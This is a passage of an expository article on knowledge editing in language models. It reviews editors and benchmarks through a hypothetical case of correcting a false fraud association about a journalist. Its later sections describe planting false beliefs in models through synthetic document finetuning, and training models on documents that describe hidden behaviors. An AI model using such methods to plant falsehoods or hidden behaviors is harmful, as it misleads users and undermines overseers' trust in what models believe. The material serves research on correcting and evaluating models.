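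Developers can easily work around this by testing candidate layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combined tracing with a trial of eight bands of layers on 1,000 facts, and chose layers 3 to 10 for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The gain from tracing can also be slight. In a model that handles both images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits to layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers, though the traced layers did better on a more demanding test of generality.

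The dispute undermines the inference that a successful edit has removed the association. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a broader behavior, truthfulness, and looked at attention instead of the feed-forward part. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within attention), chosen because truthfulness seemed to be represented there. Wang and Veitch computed the best possible adjustment for 16 randomly chosen heads, and it often worked just as well. A model can evidently be steered from many places, most of which have no special connection with the behavior.

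Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for facts. They suggest that information builds up across the layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If they are right, an edit at layer 6 could make the model call Marrick a court reporter without changing the weights in layer 17 that used to produce "fraud".

### The old association beside the new one

ROME's constraint covers one key in one matrix. The new value replaces the old one there, but the model can still produce the false association in other ways. Other layers may also hold it, and a misspelled name or a phrase like "the *Courier*'s crime correspondent" produces a different key. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle first need two separate edits. An edit to what follows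 Marrick's name may therefore not affect the response to a prompt that starts with the fraud and asks who committed it.

*CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) is meant to weaken the old association during the edit. An editor like MEMIT computes a vector that pushes the model toward the new answer. CoME computes a second vector for the old answer in the same way. The two vectors overlap because both help the model answer the same prompt fluently, so CoME removes the shared part from the second vector before subtracting it from the first. It also limits the subtraction to the 20% of entries where it is largest, because subtracting everywhere damaged unrelated answers.

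Adding CoME to MEMIT has a small benefit. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it raised success on reworded questions from 88.6% to 91.1% but lowered the locality score by half a point. These scores are weak evidence that the old association is gone, because a model passes when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the old one is still likely.

Jung, Lee and Lim, who had also worked on CoME, later tried leaving the weights unchanged in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026). Their system, LightEdit, stores corrections outside the model and adds the relevant one to the input when a question calls for it. They observe that the old answer may keep a high probability even when the correct fact is in the input, so LightEdit also lowers the score of the old answer's first token when the model begins its reply. In effect, this combines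 retrieval with a mild output filter. LightEdit did very well on their tests, but anyone who ran the model without it would get the old answer back.

### When there is nothing to put in its place

All of these methods require the developer to know what the model should say instead. ROME's search for v∗ needs a new object whose probability it can raise. MEMIT defines a request as a subject, a relation and an object, and doesn't allow two requests to give different objects for the same subject and relation. This works for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which has one answer, but not for (Tilda Marrick, convicted of, fraud), because a person can have several convictions or none, and "not convicted" is not an object that a model could recall. Any ordinary way of finishing "Tilda Marrick was convicted of" accuses her of something.

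The standard tests don't expose this difficulty. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, replaces one definite object with another, such as one city with another. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of its 20,877 replacement objects are a single token long in Llama 3's tokenizer. The target "has never been convicted of a crime" is much longer and doesn't name a definite object.

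A developer could turn the statement into a question, "Did a court ever convict Tilda Marrick?", and make "No" the new object. This would probably work on that question. But the edit acts at the end of her name, before the model reads what follows, so it might also make "No" a more likely answer to "Is Tilda Marrick a journalist?"

Fact Erasure, one of the variants that Hase and colleagues tried, needs no replacement answer because it simply minimizes the probability of the existing one. For Marrick, that would mean lowering the probability of "fraud" after "was convicted of", which would raise the probability of other words. If the weights hold a loose connection between her name and crime reports, as the co-occurrence experiments by Zhang, Li and Wu suggest, much of the probability could shift to "theft" or "embezzlement". In another variant, Tracing Reversal, they changed the answer to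 whatever the model had produced when noise obscured the subject's name. This is an appealing target for a spurious association because it amounts to treating her as a stranger. It would help with a yes-or-no question if the model's default answer is that a stranger has no convictions, but not with "was convicted of", which the model would complete with a crime even for a stranger.

The remaining edit, which fits the format best, is to set her occupation to court reporter and leave out convictions. This fact is short and true, and it explains why her name appears beside so many crimes. But a court reporter can also have a criminal record, so the new fact doesn't logically exclude the old claim, and nothing in the formula makes the model's answer about the conviction change when its answer about her job does.

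## Tests of locality and ripple effects after an edit

A developer has to question the edited model to find out whether correcting Tilda Marrick's occupation also changed the answer about her conviction, or answers about other people. The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. The first benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) made editing look like an almost solved problem.

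### How CounterFact and zsRE score an edit

Each item in CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME in 2022, replaces a true fact with a false one. In one example, the edit makes the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine. The benchmark then compares the probabilities of two words:

- **Success:** after "Pierre Curie's area of work is", the model should find "medicine" more probable than "physics".
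- **Rewording:** the same should hold after a paraphrase, such as "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of".
- **Unrelated facts:** after "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is", "physics" should still be more probable than "medicine". Millikan was a physicist too, and the new answer spreads most easily to people like him.

The other common benchmark, zsRE, has a stricter test of success, because the new answer must be the model's first choice. But its unrelated questions can be on any topic, so they rarely detect damage. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE score for unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it lowered the CounterFact score for facts about similar people from 78.1% to 40.4%.

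The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for success, 99.1% for rewording and 78.9% for unrelated facts, compared with 83.0% on unrelated facts for the unedited model. But CounterFact's success test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. An edit from "physics" to "medicine" passes if "medicine" has a probability of 2% and "physics" 1%, even if the model would write something else. For Marrick, "court reporter" would only have to be more probable than "fraudster".

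CounterFact also tests the reverse of her case, replacing truths with falsehoods. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, 2024) point out that almost all editing tests do this, and that earlier work found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct an error.

### What happened when the model had to write the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. For example, they asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola), then asked again who her spouse was. They made one edit at a time, let the model answer freely, and used another language model to judge the answer.

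Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The new questions were somewhat harder, but that explains little of the drop. When Yang and colleagues applied their scoring to CounterFact, the average across three models fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and on zsRE it fell from 95.6% to 43.8%.

They traced the inflated scores to four features of the usual tests, using 3,000 questions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

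| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Make the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The first change matters because the usual tests reuse the exact prompt from the edit, whereas real users phrase things in their own way.

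The second removes teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. If the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives credit if the model then predicts "Coppola". In a real conversation, the model has to continue from its own wrong token.

The third change removes partial credit. The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so an answer with the right first name but the wrong surname still scores above zero.

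The fourth had the largest effect. The usual tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would have written next. One edited model gave the right answer, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Under this scoring, "a court reporter who was convicted of fraud" would count as a successful correction for Marrick, because the test would score only "court reporter".

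Some of the failures were milder, such as a model repeating the right name over and over, so the 55.6% probably understates how often ROME changed the fact itself. But it is much closer than 98.5% to what a user would experience. Rewording the questions also lowered ROME's success on Llama 3, from 69.1% on the original wording to 57.0% on paraphrases across the full set of questions.

In the same experiments, a single edit did little damage to unrelated answers. This is only weak evidence that edits are local, because the locality questions came from zsRE.

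### RippleEdits and the facts that ought to follow

A model may answer the edited question correctly but fail to update its answers to related questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for this. The paper describes the benchmark as 5,000 edits, but the three groups it lists add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added or changed in the public database Wikidata, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 about popular ones. The edits in the last two groups are false.

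Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions under six criteria. The benchmark's example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column applies the same criteria to an edit that makes Marrick a court reporter.

| Criterion | After adding a sibling for Prince | After correcting Marrick's job |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | A list of the newspaper's court reporters includes her |
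| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Her workplace includes the courtroom press seats |
| Compositionality II (facts that lead to the subject) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The author of the fraud trial report is a court reporter |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | "T. Marrick" is a court reporter too |
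| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | If she also teaches, she is still a teacher |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | Her birthplace is unchanged |

The first four criteria test changes that should happen, and the last two test whether other facts about the subject survive.

Cohen and colleagues scored the methods generously. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. They also accepted an answer if the right name appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. The weight-editing methods still averaged only 38 to 66%, depending on the model and the group of facts.

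The edited models got at least 86.8% of the alias questions right in every setting. They did much worse on other criteria, and no method was best on all of them. On GPT-2 XL, MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, scored 39.1% on logical generalization, compared with 26.5% for ROME and 29.0% for MEMIT. But on the two kinds of compositional question, MEND scored only 17.0% and 13.6%, while ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 39%.

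Edits to facts about popular subjects did especially poorly. ROME's score for logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. A popular subject has more facts attached to it, and more of them have to change together. Marrick is obscure, so an edit to a fact about her may work a little better.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results without changing the model's weights, by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that" and before the question. Averaged over the three groups, this method beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For popular subjects, it raised LLaMA's score on logical generalization from 22.0% to 57.2%, and on relation specificity from 20.6% to 78.0%.

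This makes sense because a sentence in the prompt lets the model use the new fact in its reasoning and leaves the stored facts about everyone else untouched. Failures with the prompt were also less harmful. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% with ROME. For Marrick, "unknown" would be far better than an invented conviction. But the correction lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt, so this works like retrieval that always finds the correction.

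### Missing ripples and unwanted side effects

An edit may fail to change related facts that should change, and it may also alter facts that should stay the same. A single average can hide both problems. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. Its positive ripple rate is the share of related facts that change as they should. Its negative ripple rate is the share of facts that the model had right and should have kept but gets wrong after the edit.

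For five methods on GPT-J, the average rate of wanted changes (the positive rate) was 62.5%, and the average rate of unwanted changes (the negative rate) was 64.7%. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, did slightly better than ROME on wanted changes (66.8% against 60.5%) but worse on unwanted ones (71.2% against 65.9%). So an editor that spreads a change more widely doesn't necessarily spread it to the right facts. The negative rate was measured on facts chosen for their closeness to the edit, so it doesn't mean that one edit ruins most of what a model knows.

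Huang and colleagues also proposed a method that plans the changes to an edited fact and its neighbors together, and rejects an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. On Llama 3, it scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with AlphaEdit's 60.5% and 55.7%. Its success rate on the edited fact itself was slightly lower, at 96.2% against 99.2%. This is progress, but the method needs a list of which neighbors should change and which should not. For Marrick, a person or program would have to list the conviction among the facts that should change.

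RippleEdits scores are hard to compare across studies. Park and Jo ran 100 edits from the benchmark on newer models, and between 18 and 99 passed the initial check, depending on the model and method. Since the benchmark scores ripple effects only for edits that pass, a weak editing method may be scored on only a few easy cases.

Larger models have the same two problems. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method they had adapted to train the model toward a new fact. Editing tended to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. They reported that, in open-ended answers, editing spread too far 35% of the time and left the old knowledge in place 20% of the time. The figures for unlearning were 15% and 35%.

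Editing also produced more contradictions (30% versus 12%). For example, a model might call Paris the capital of Germany in one answer and the capital of France in another. An edited model could similarly describe Marrick as a reporter in one conversation and a convict in the next. Larger models needed more training examples before they changed, but Luo and colleagues found that they then kept unrelated knowledge more reliably.

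### Why a change reaches some facts and misses others

One explanation concerns which weights two facts depend on. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability gives, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

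GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y))

It is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A short calculation shows why it should matter. Suppose a developer changes the weights by a small step, η∇P(x), to make x more probable. The probability of y then changes by approximately

η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y) = η × ‖∇P(x)‖ × ‖∇P(y)‖ × GradSim(x, y)

If the similarity is zero, y hardly moves, even if it follows logically from x. If the similarity is high, y moves even if it contradicts x. (ROME doesn't take a small step along the gradient, so for ROME the formula is only a rough guide.)

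Qin and colleagues tested the idea with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Facts with more similar gradients did receive more of the wanted change, with a correlation as high as 0.85. Their running example makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and it goes wrong in three ways:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the model also answers "Syria". The gradients for the sentences with and without "not" are very similar.
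- Asked what language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer is closer to that of the edit.
- An edit made in one language often has little effect in another. In a bilingual Chinese and English model, the gradients for the two versions of a fact had almost nothing in common.

The first failure resembles the result of the Copperton experiment, in which a model learned to associate two names but hardly distinguished "is" from "is not". If Marrick's name is associated with fraud in the same loose way, an edit may replace one loose association with another.

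Gradient similarity was much less useful for predicting side effects. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should leave unchanged. For those facts, the similarity between the model's hidden states for two facts is a better predictor.

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and measured changes in perplexity on 30,319 Wikidata facts. Perplexity rises as the model gives the correct words less probability. The number of database links between two facts did not consistently predict how much editing one would damage the other, but facts whose representations inside the model were similar to the edited fact's were more likely to change. Checking only those similar facts caught about 90% of the total effect with 10% of the computation.

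They also report that the best existing editor severely damaged 16.51% of unrelated facts. That figure warrants some caution, because they found elsewhere that a single edit significantly changed only a few facts. The share probably depends a good deal on how many edits are made and what counts as severe.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the two predictors directly in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. For each pair of facts, they calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of each subject's name, in one middle layer. Across five editors and three models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the side effects, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Baser and colleagues selected their 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to make correlations look stronger, but this applies to both predictors.

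Hidden-state similarity fits ROME's mathematics well, since an edit affects any subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's key. It also explains how editing a political fact can change an answer about music.

In their analysis of GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that related facts with moderately similar keys showed more of the desired changes. Desired changes became less frequent when the keys were very similar but the facts needed different new answers. Facts in crowded regions had the most unwanted changes, and Marrick's region may well be crowded.

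None of this evidence establishes a cause, because the researchers observed existing similarities in the models and did not alter them. Still, before editing a model's information about Marrick, a developer could list the people whose hidden states are closest to hers and check the model's answers about them first.

### What many edits in a row do to a model

A company would receive requests for corrections over months. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits one after another and then testing them all with their realistic scoring. Across methods and models, only 9.3% of the edits still worked at the end, and 21.3% of unrelated answers were still right. ROME and MEMIT ended at 0.2% or less on every model.

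Fine-tuning kept 40.5% of its edits on average but badly damaged unrelated answers. On Llama 3, it preserved only 0.4% of them. GRACE, which stores its edits in an added module, preserved every unrelated answer, but no more than 2.2% of its edits worked.

Later edits also undid earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts to Llama 3, the first batch worked well until they added the others, and then it deteriorated sharply. MEMIT did better when they made all 1,000 edits in one batch than when they made them in sequence, though no method they tried in batches reached 30%. A company could therefore save up its corrections, but the chatbot would keep calling Marrick a convict in the meantime.

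Damage can begin well before 1,000 edits. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one ROME edit barely affected the model's perplexity on nearby facts. After 50 edits to scattered facts, that perplexity had risen by more than 900, and the model was producing repetitive nonsense. MEMIT remained stable through 200 edits.

AlphaEdit has improved matters considerably. The table gives results from Huang and colleagues for Llama 3 after 2,000 successive edit requests.

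| Method | CounterFact success | CounterFact unrelated facts | zsRE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 45.4% | 1.9% |
| MEMIT | 62.6% | 47.4% | 32.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.8% | 65.6% | 94.0% |

CounterFact tests which of two words a model prefers, so random choice would score about 50%. ROME's 61.5% is consistent with a nearly useless model, and its zsRE score confirms this. AlphaEdit's edits survive, but the edited model gets about a third of unrelated facts wrong. These are also the older benchmarks, on which single edits looked much better than they did when the model wrote freely.

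### When it is unclear what should change

All of these tests need an answer key. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as every fact a model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. This definition works if only one such world is possible, but Hase and colleagues argue that there are often several.

If a developer edits a model to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, the edit doesn't determine which nationality the model should then give for Obama. The two could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have debated for decades how to choose among such possibilities. The problem is especially common with negative statements. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it isn't obvious where the prime minister lives instead.

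"No court has ever convicted Tilda Marrick of fraud" is also a negative statement. If the model previously treated her as the person convicted in the fraud trial, the edit does not determine whether the court convicted someone else or acquitted the defendant.

But Marrick's case is easier than Obama's in one respect. The correction is true, so a tester can check the model's answers against real facts, such as whom the court convicted. Nobody can look up what else would be true if Pierre Curie had worked in medicine. Much of the problem that Hase and colleagues describe comes from testing editors on invented facts, so it shrinks when the goal is to correct an error.

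Some related questions have no definite answer after an edit. Marrick would be more likely to pass a background check without a fraud conviction, but she could fail one for another reason. A good correction should make the model more likely to say she would pass, but it is hard to say by how much. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. This should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about the new figure.

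*RippleBench* (2025) turns a source such as Wikipedia into multiple-choice questions at increasing distances from the target of an edit or other intervention, and plots how much the model's accuracy changes at each distance. By design, it has no standard for a good curve, so the user must judge the result. For Marrick, a large change close to her name could mean that the correction had reached related facts or damaged them, and a tester would have to read the answers to tell which.

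One way to define the right amount of change is to calculate it. Hase and colleagues use Bayesian probability, in which new evidence about one fact changes the probability of others by a fixed rule. If Marrick's chance of having a conviction depends only on her occupation, the rule is

P(convicted) = sum over occupations of P(convicted, given the occupation) × P(occupation)

Suppose the model initially gives a 70% probability that she is a professional fraudster and 30% that she is a court reporter. Suppose 95% of professional fraudsters and 1% of court reporters have a conviction. The probability that she has a conviction is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 67%. If an edit lowers "fraudster" to 2% and raises "court reporter" to 98%, that probability should fall to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 3%.

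The result depends on the 1%, which is a background belief about court reporters in general. Two careful people could start with different figures and reach different conclusions from the same edit. Hase and colleagues note that editing tests had ignored what the model already believed. They also note that an edit consists only of a prompt and a new answer, without a source or an explanation.

Researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of artificial text, so that they could know the correct answers exactly. In this text, some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected their probable occupation. The researchers then edited individual facts by fine-tuning and compared the model's answers with the correct ones, which they calculated using Bayesian inference.

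The edits always changed the target fact and barely affected other subjects. But when a second fact about the same subject should also have changed, the edited model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, editing where a writer had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but did not.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, because theirs could memorize facts but had little ability to reason. Their experiment is still close to the edit that seemed most suitable for Marrick, which corrects only her occupation. A developer who tries that edit should ask the model directly about the conviction before assuming that it is gone.

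## Whether a corrected model holds the new belief

An edited model may call Tilda Marrick a court reporter and still treat her as a convict. Researchers discuss such inconsistencies in terms of belief. They say a model believes a claim if it states the claim, uses it in reasoning and maintains it when challenged, whether or not the model has experiences.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving a model a new belief. They wrote 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility and tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe them one at a time.

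| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Donald Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

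The first method was prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second method was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

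### How to test for a belief

Some tests check whether the model uses a claim without being reminded of it. One of the egregious claims is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A downstream task is practical work that depends on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications is about a consequence, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and doesn't mention the temperature. In a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from guesses, the model might estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how long an oven lasts at the temperature it runs at.

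A tester could ask the model for a speaker's biography of Marrick, then whether she could get a visa that is denied to people with convictions, then roughly how many of her newspaper's staff have a criminal record.

Other tests press the model to abandon the claim. In one, the system prompt tells the model that it has just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model reads a passage that supports the claim and has to find what is false in it. In the hardest, Claude Sonnet 4 argues against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

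The remaining tests use a probe, a simple classifier that labels a statement true or false from the numbers in the model's hidden state. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 statements about ordinary facts, then applied it to the planted claims. A claim passed if the probe labeled it true and the real fact false.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter, adversarial probe. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each on a different topic, and left another 20 topics alone. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. This probe can learn whatever distinguishes planted falsehoods from truths in general, so they treat its errors as evidence that the model really believes the planted claim.

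### What each method achieved

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Added documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the claim in tasks and reasoning | Usually, less for egregious claims | Rarely | Usually, less for egregious claims |
| Keeping it under scrutiny and in debate | Often gave it up | Poor | Usually kept it, except for some egregious claims |
| Standard probe | Mostly labeled true, except the most egregious | Poor | Mostly labeled true, except the most egregious |
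| Adversarial probe | Mostly labeled false | Mostly labeled false | Missed every claim about events after the training data and 3 of the 5 about earlier events |

AlphaEdit often instilled one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. One subtle claim was that financial traders unconsciously choose prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. Asked whether finance students should study psychology and neuroscience, the model trained on documents recommended both and cited the invented research. The edited model gave the usual case for each side and never mentioned Fibonacci. The edited model also reported the Kansas vote correctly when the researchers told it to answer from what it actually believed.

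The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a slight disadvantage because it is designed to change short facts, whereas each of these claims came with several paragraphs of supporting story. Slocum and colleagues had to break the stories into single sentences. If a sentence was too short ("The amendment passed by 52%-48%"), the model couldn't connect it with the others, and if it was too long, the edit became tied to the surrounding words. Making more edits per sentence did not help. "Tilda Marrick is a court reporter" is much closer to the kind of fact AlphaEdit was designed for, so an edit would probably work better on that claim than on the Kansas vote. But the ripple tests also used short facts, and edits often failed to spread there.

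The prompted model, by contrast, used the claims in its work but gave many of them up when challenged. In the Kansas debate, it eventually conceded that its account was "indeed problematic", while the model trained on documents kept attributing the result to high turnout in rural counties.

Variety among the documents seems to have made the difference. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and generated them from fewer distinct ideas, the model answered direct questions just as well but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. The form of the text mattered in the Copperton experiment too. The belief also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the documents were in English.

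Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept asserting the planted claims at about the same rate whether it reasoned briefly or for 1,200 tokens, and it rarely changed its position partway through. On cakes, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still concluded 450°F.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question. On most tests, that probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted a claim. A developer could take the same measurement for "Tilda Marrick has no convictions" before deciding how to correct the model.

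A more basic objection is that a model might pass these tests by role-playing a model that believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish belief from role-play. Slocum and colleagues looked for a difference by telling an unmodified Llama to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. When a wrong answer would have harmed someone, it also dropped subtle claims and false past events far more often than the trained model did. The LessWrong post also considers testing with harmful beliefs, but finds this only a slight improvement, because models sometimes role-play those too.

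Whether a model holds the new belief or only acts as if it does matters less for a correction than for safety research. If the model acted as if Marrick were innocent in every conversation, she would have little reason to object. The risk is that it might return to the false association under pressure, which the debate and scrutiny tests can detect.

### From planting a falsehood to correcting one

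All 24 claims in the tests were false, whereas Marrick needs the model to believe a true one. The tests are still relevant because in both cases the developer wants a different answer from the one the model's weights favor. Her correction most resembles the false claims about past events, such as the Kansas vote. It contradicts what the model learned from its training text, but a court reporter having a clean record is consistent with basic science and history.

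A true correction should be easier to keep than a false one, since the model's other knowledge may support it. The model was trained on twenty pages that describe Marrick as a reporter, it has learned generally how bylines work, and it may have learned who was convicted of the fraud. An opponent looking for contradictions would find them in the old story. In Slocum's debates, the opponent argued for the truth and still usually failed to change the trained model's answer.

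But those debates also suggest that this support may not help much. Llama 3.3 had presumably trained on plenty of accurate coverage of the Kansas vote, but that wasn't enough for the true account to prevail. The model's knowledge of bylines might help Marrick just as little unless the new documents make the connection explicit.

Tilda Marrick's correction is also a denial, whereas the planted claims were mostly detailed stories about events. Thousands of documents stating that "no court convicted Tilda Marrick of fraud" would put her name beside "fraud" thousands more times. A model that ignored the "no" would then associate her with fraud more strongly than before. It would probably be safer to write mostly about her work (which trials she covered, whom the court convicted, how a byline works) and to deny the conviction directly in only some of the documents.

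A model that holds a new belief may also retain the old association. Qwen3-32B could still produce the correct baking temperature, but gave more weight to the incorrect one. The fraud conviction might likewise appear in a corrected model's reasoning about Marrick before the model rejects it.

### Adding documents as a fourth remedy

Synthetic document finetuning could therefore be a fourth remedy. The developer doesn't have to find the source documents or train a new model from scratch. The old reports stay in the corpus, and the new documents outweigh them.

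The planted claims usually began to take hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Even 2,000 is six times the number of pages that mention Marrick. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, plus the cost of training. The total is tiny compared with the cost of retraining a large model. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well.

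A model that writes thousands of documents about a real person will invent details. It might give Marrick a prize she never won or a colleague who doesn't exist. Slocum's method makes the trained model believe what the documents repeat, so somebody would have to check them against the facts before training.

Training on too much text about one subject can also make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Including ordinary web pages in the training mix reduced this tendency, as did putting a short label at the top of every document. The model saw the label but was not trained to produce it, and learned to raise the subject mainly when the label was present. Even with both measures, the subject came up somewhat more often than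 in the original model. This would be a problem for a reporter who wants people to stop linking her with fraud, because the chatbot could mention her in unrelated conversations.

A less obvious problem is that the model may become worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They made up the name Tavoxidine, and none of the training documents mentioned it.

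In their largest experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents describing hidden behaviors they wanted it to have. These documents often included invented companies. Before training, Qwen3-14B assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being real and 3% to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. After training, it assigned them 55% and 53%.

They then repeated the test with five false factual claims, which is closer to Marrick's case. In the table, the reality gap is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones. Decisiveness measures how consistently the model prefers one item to another across a fixed list of 500. All scores are out of 100.

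| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Capability tests | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents added to the finished model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

A loss of 15 points on capability tests would be a terrible price for correcting one answer. Grafting, the method in the last row, avoids most of it. Companies first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which is called post-training. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same change to the finished model:

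grafted weights = finished weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

The belief was weaker after grafting, but the weaker belief explains little of the benefit. Stopping the ordinary training early, at a belief score of 84.2, still gave a capability score of only 66.3. Grafting requires the base model, which an outside developer may not have.

The label that Slocum and colleagues used also reduces reality drift. In the experiment on hidden behaviors, it lowered the average probability that made-up things were real from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it weakened the intended behavior by about 13 points out of 100.

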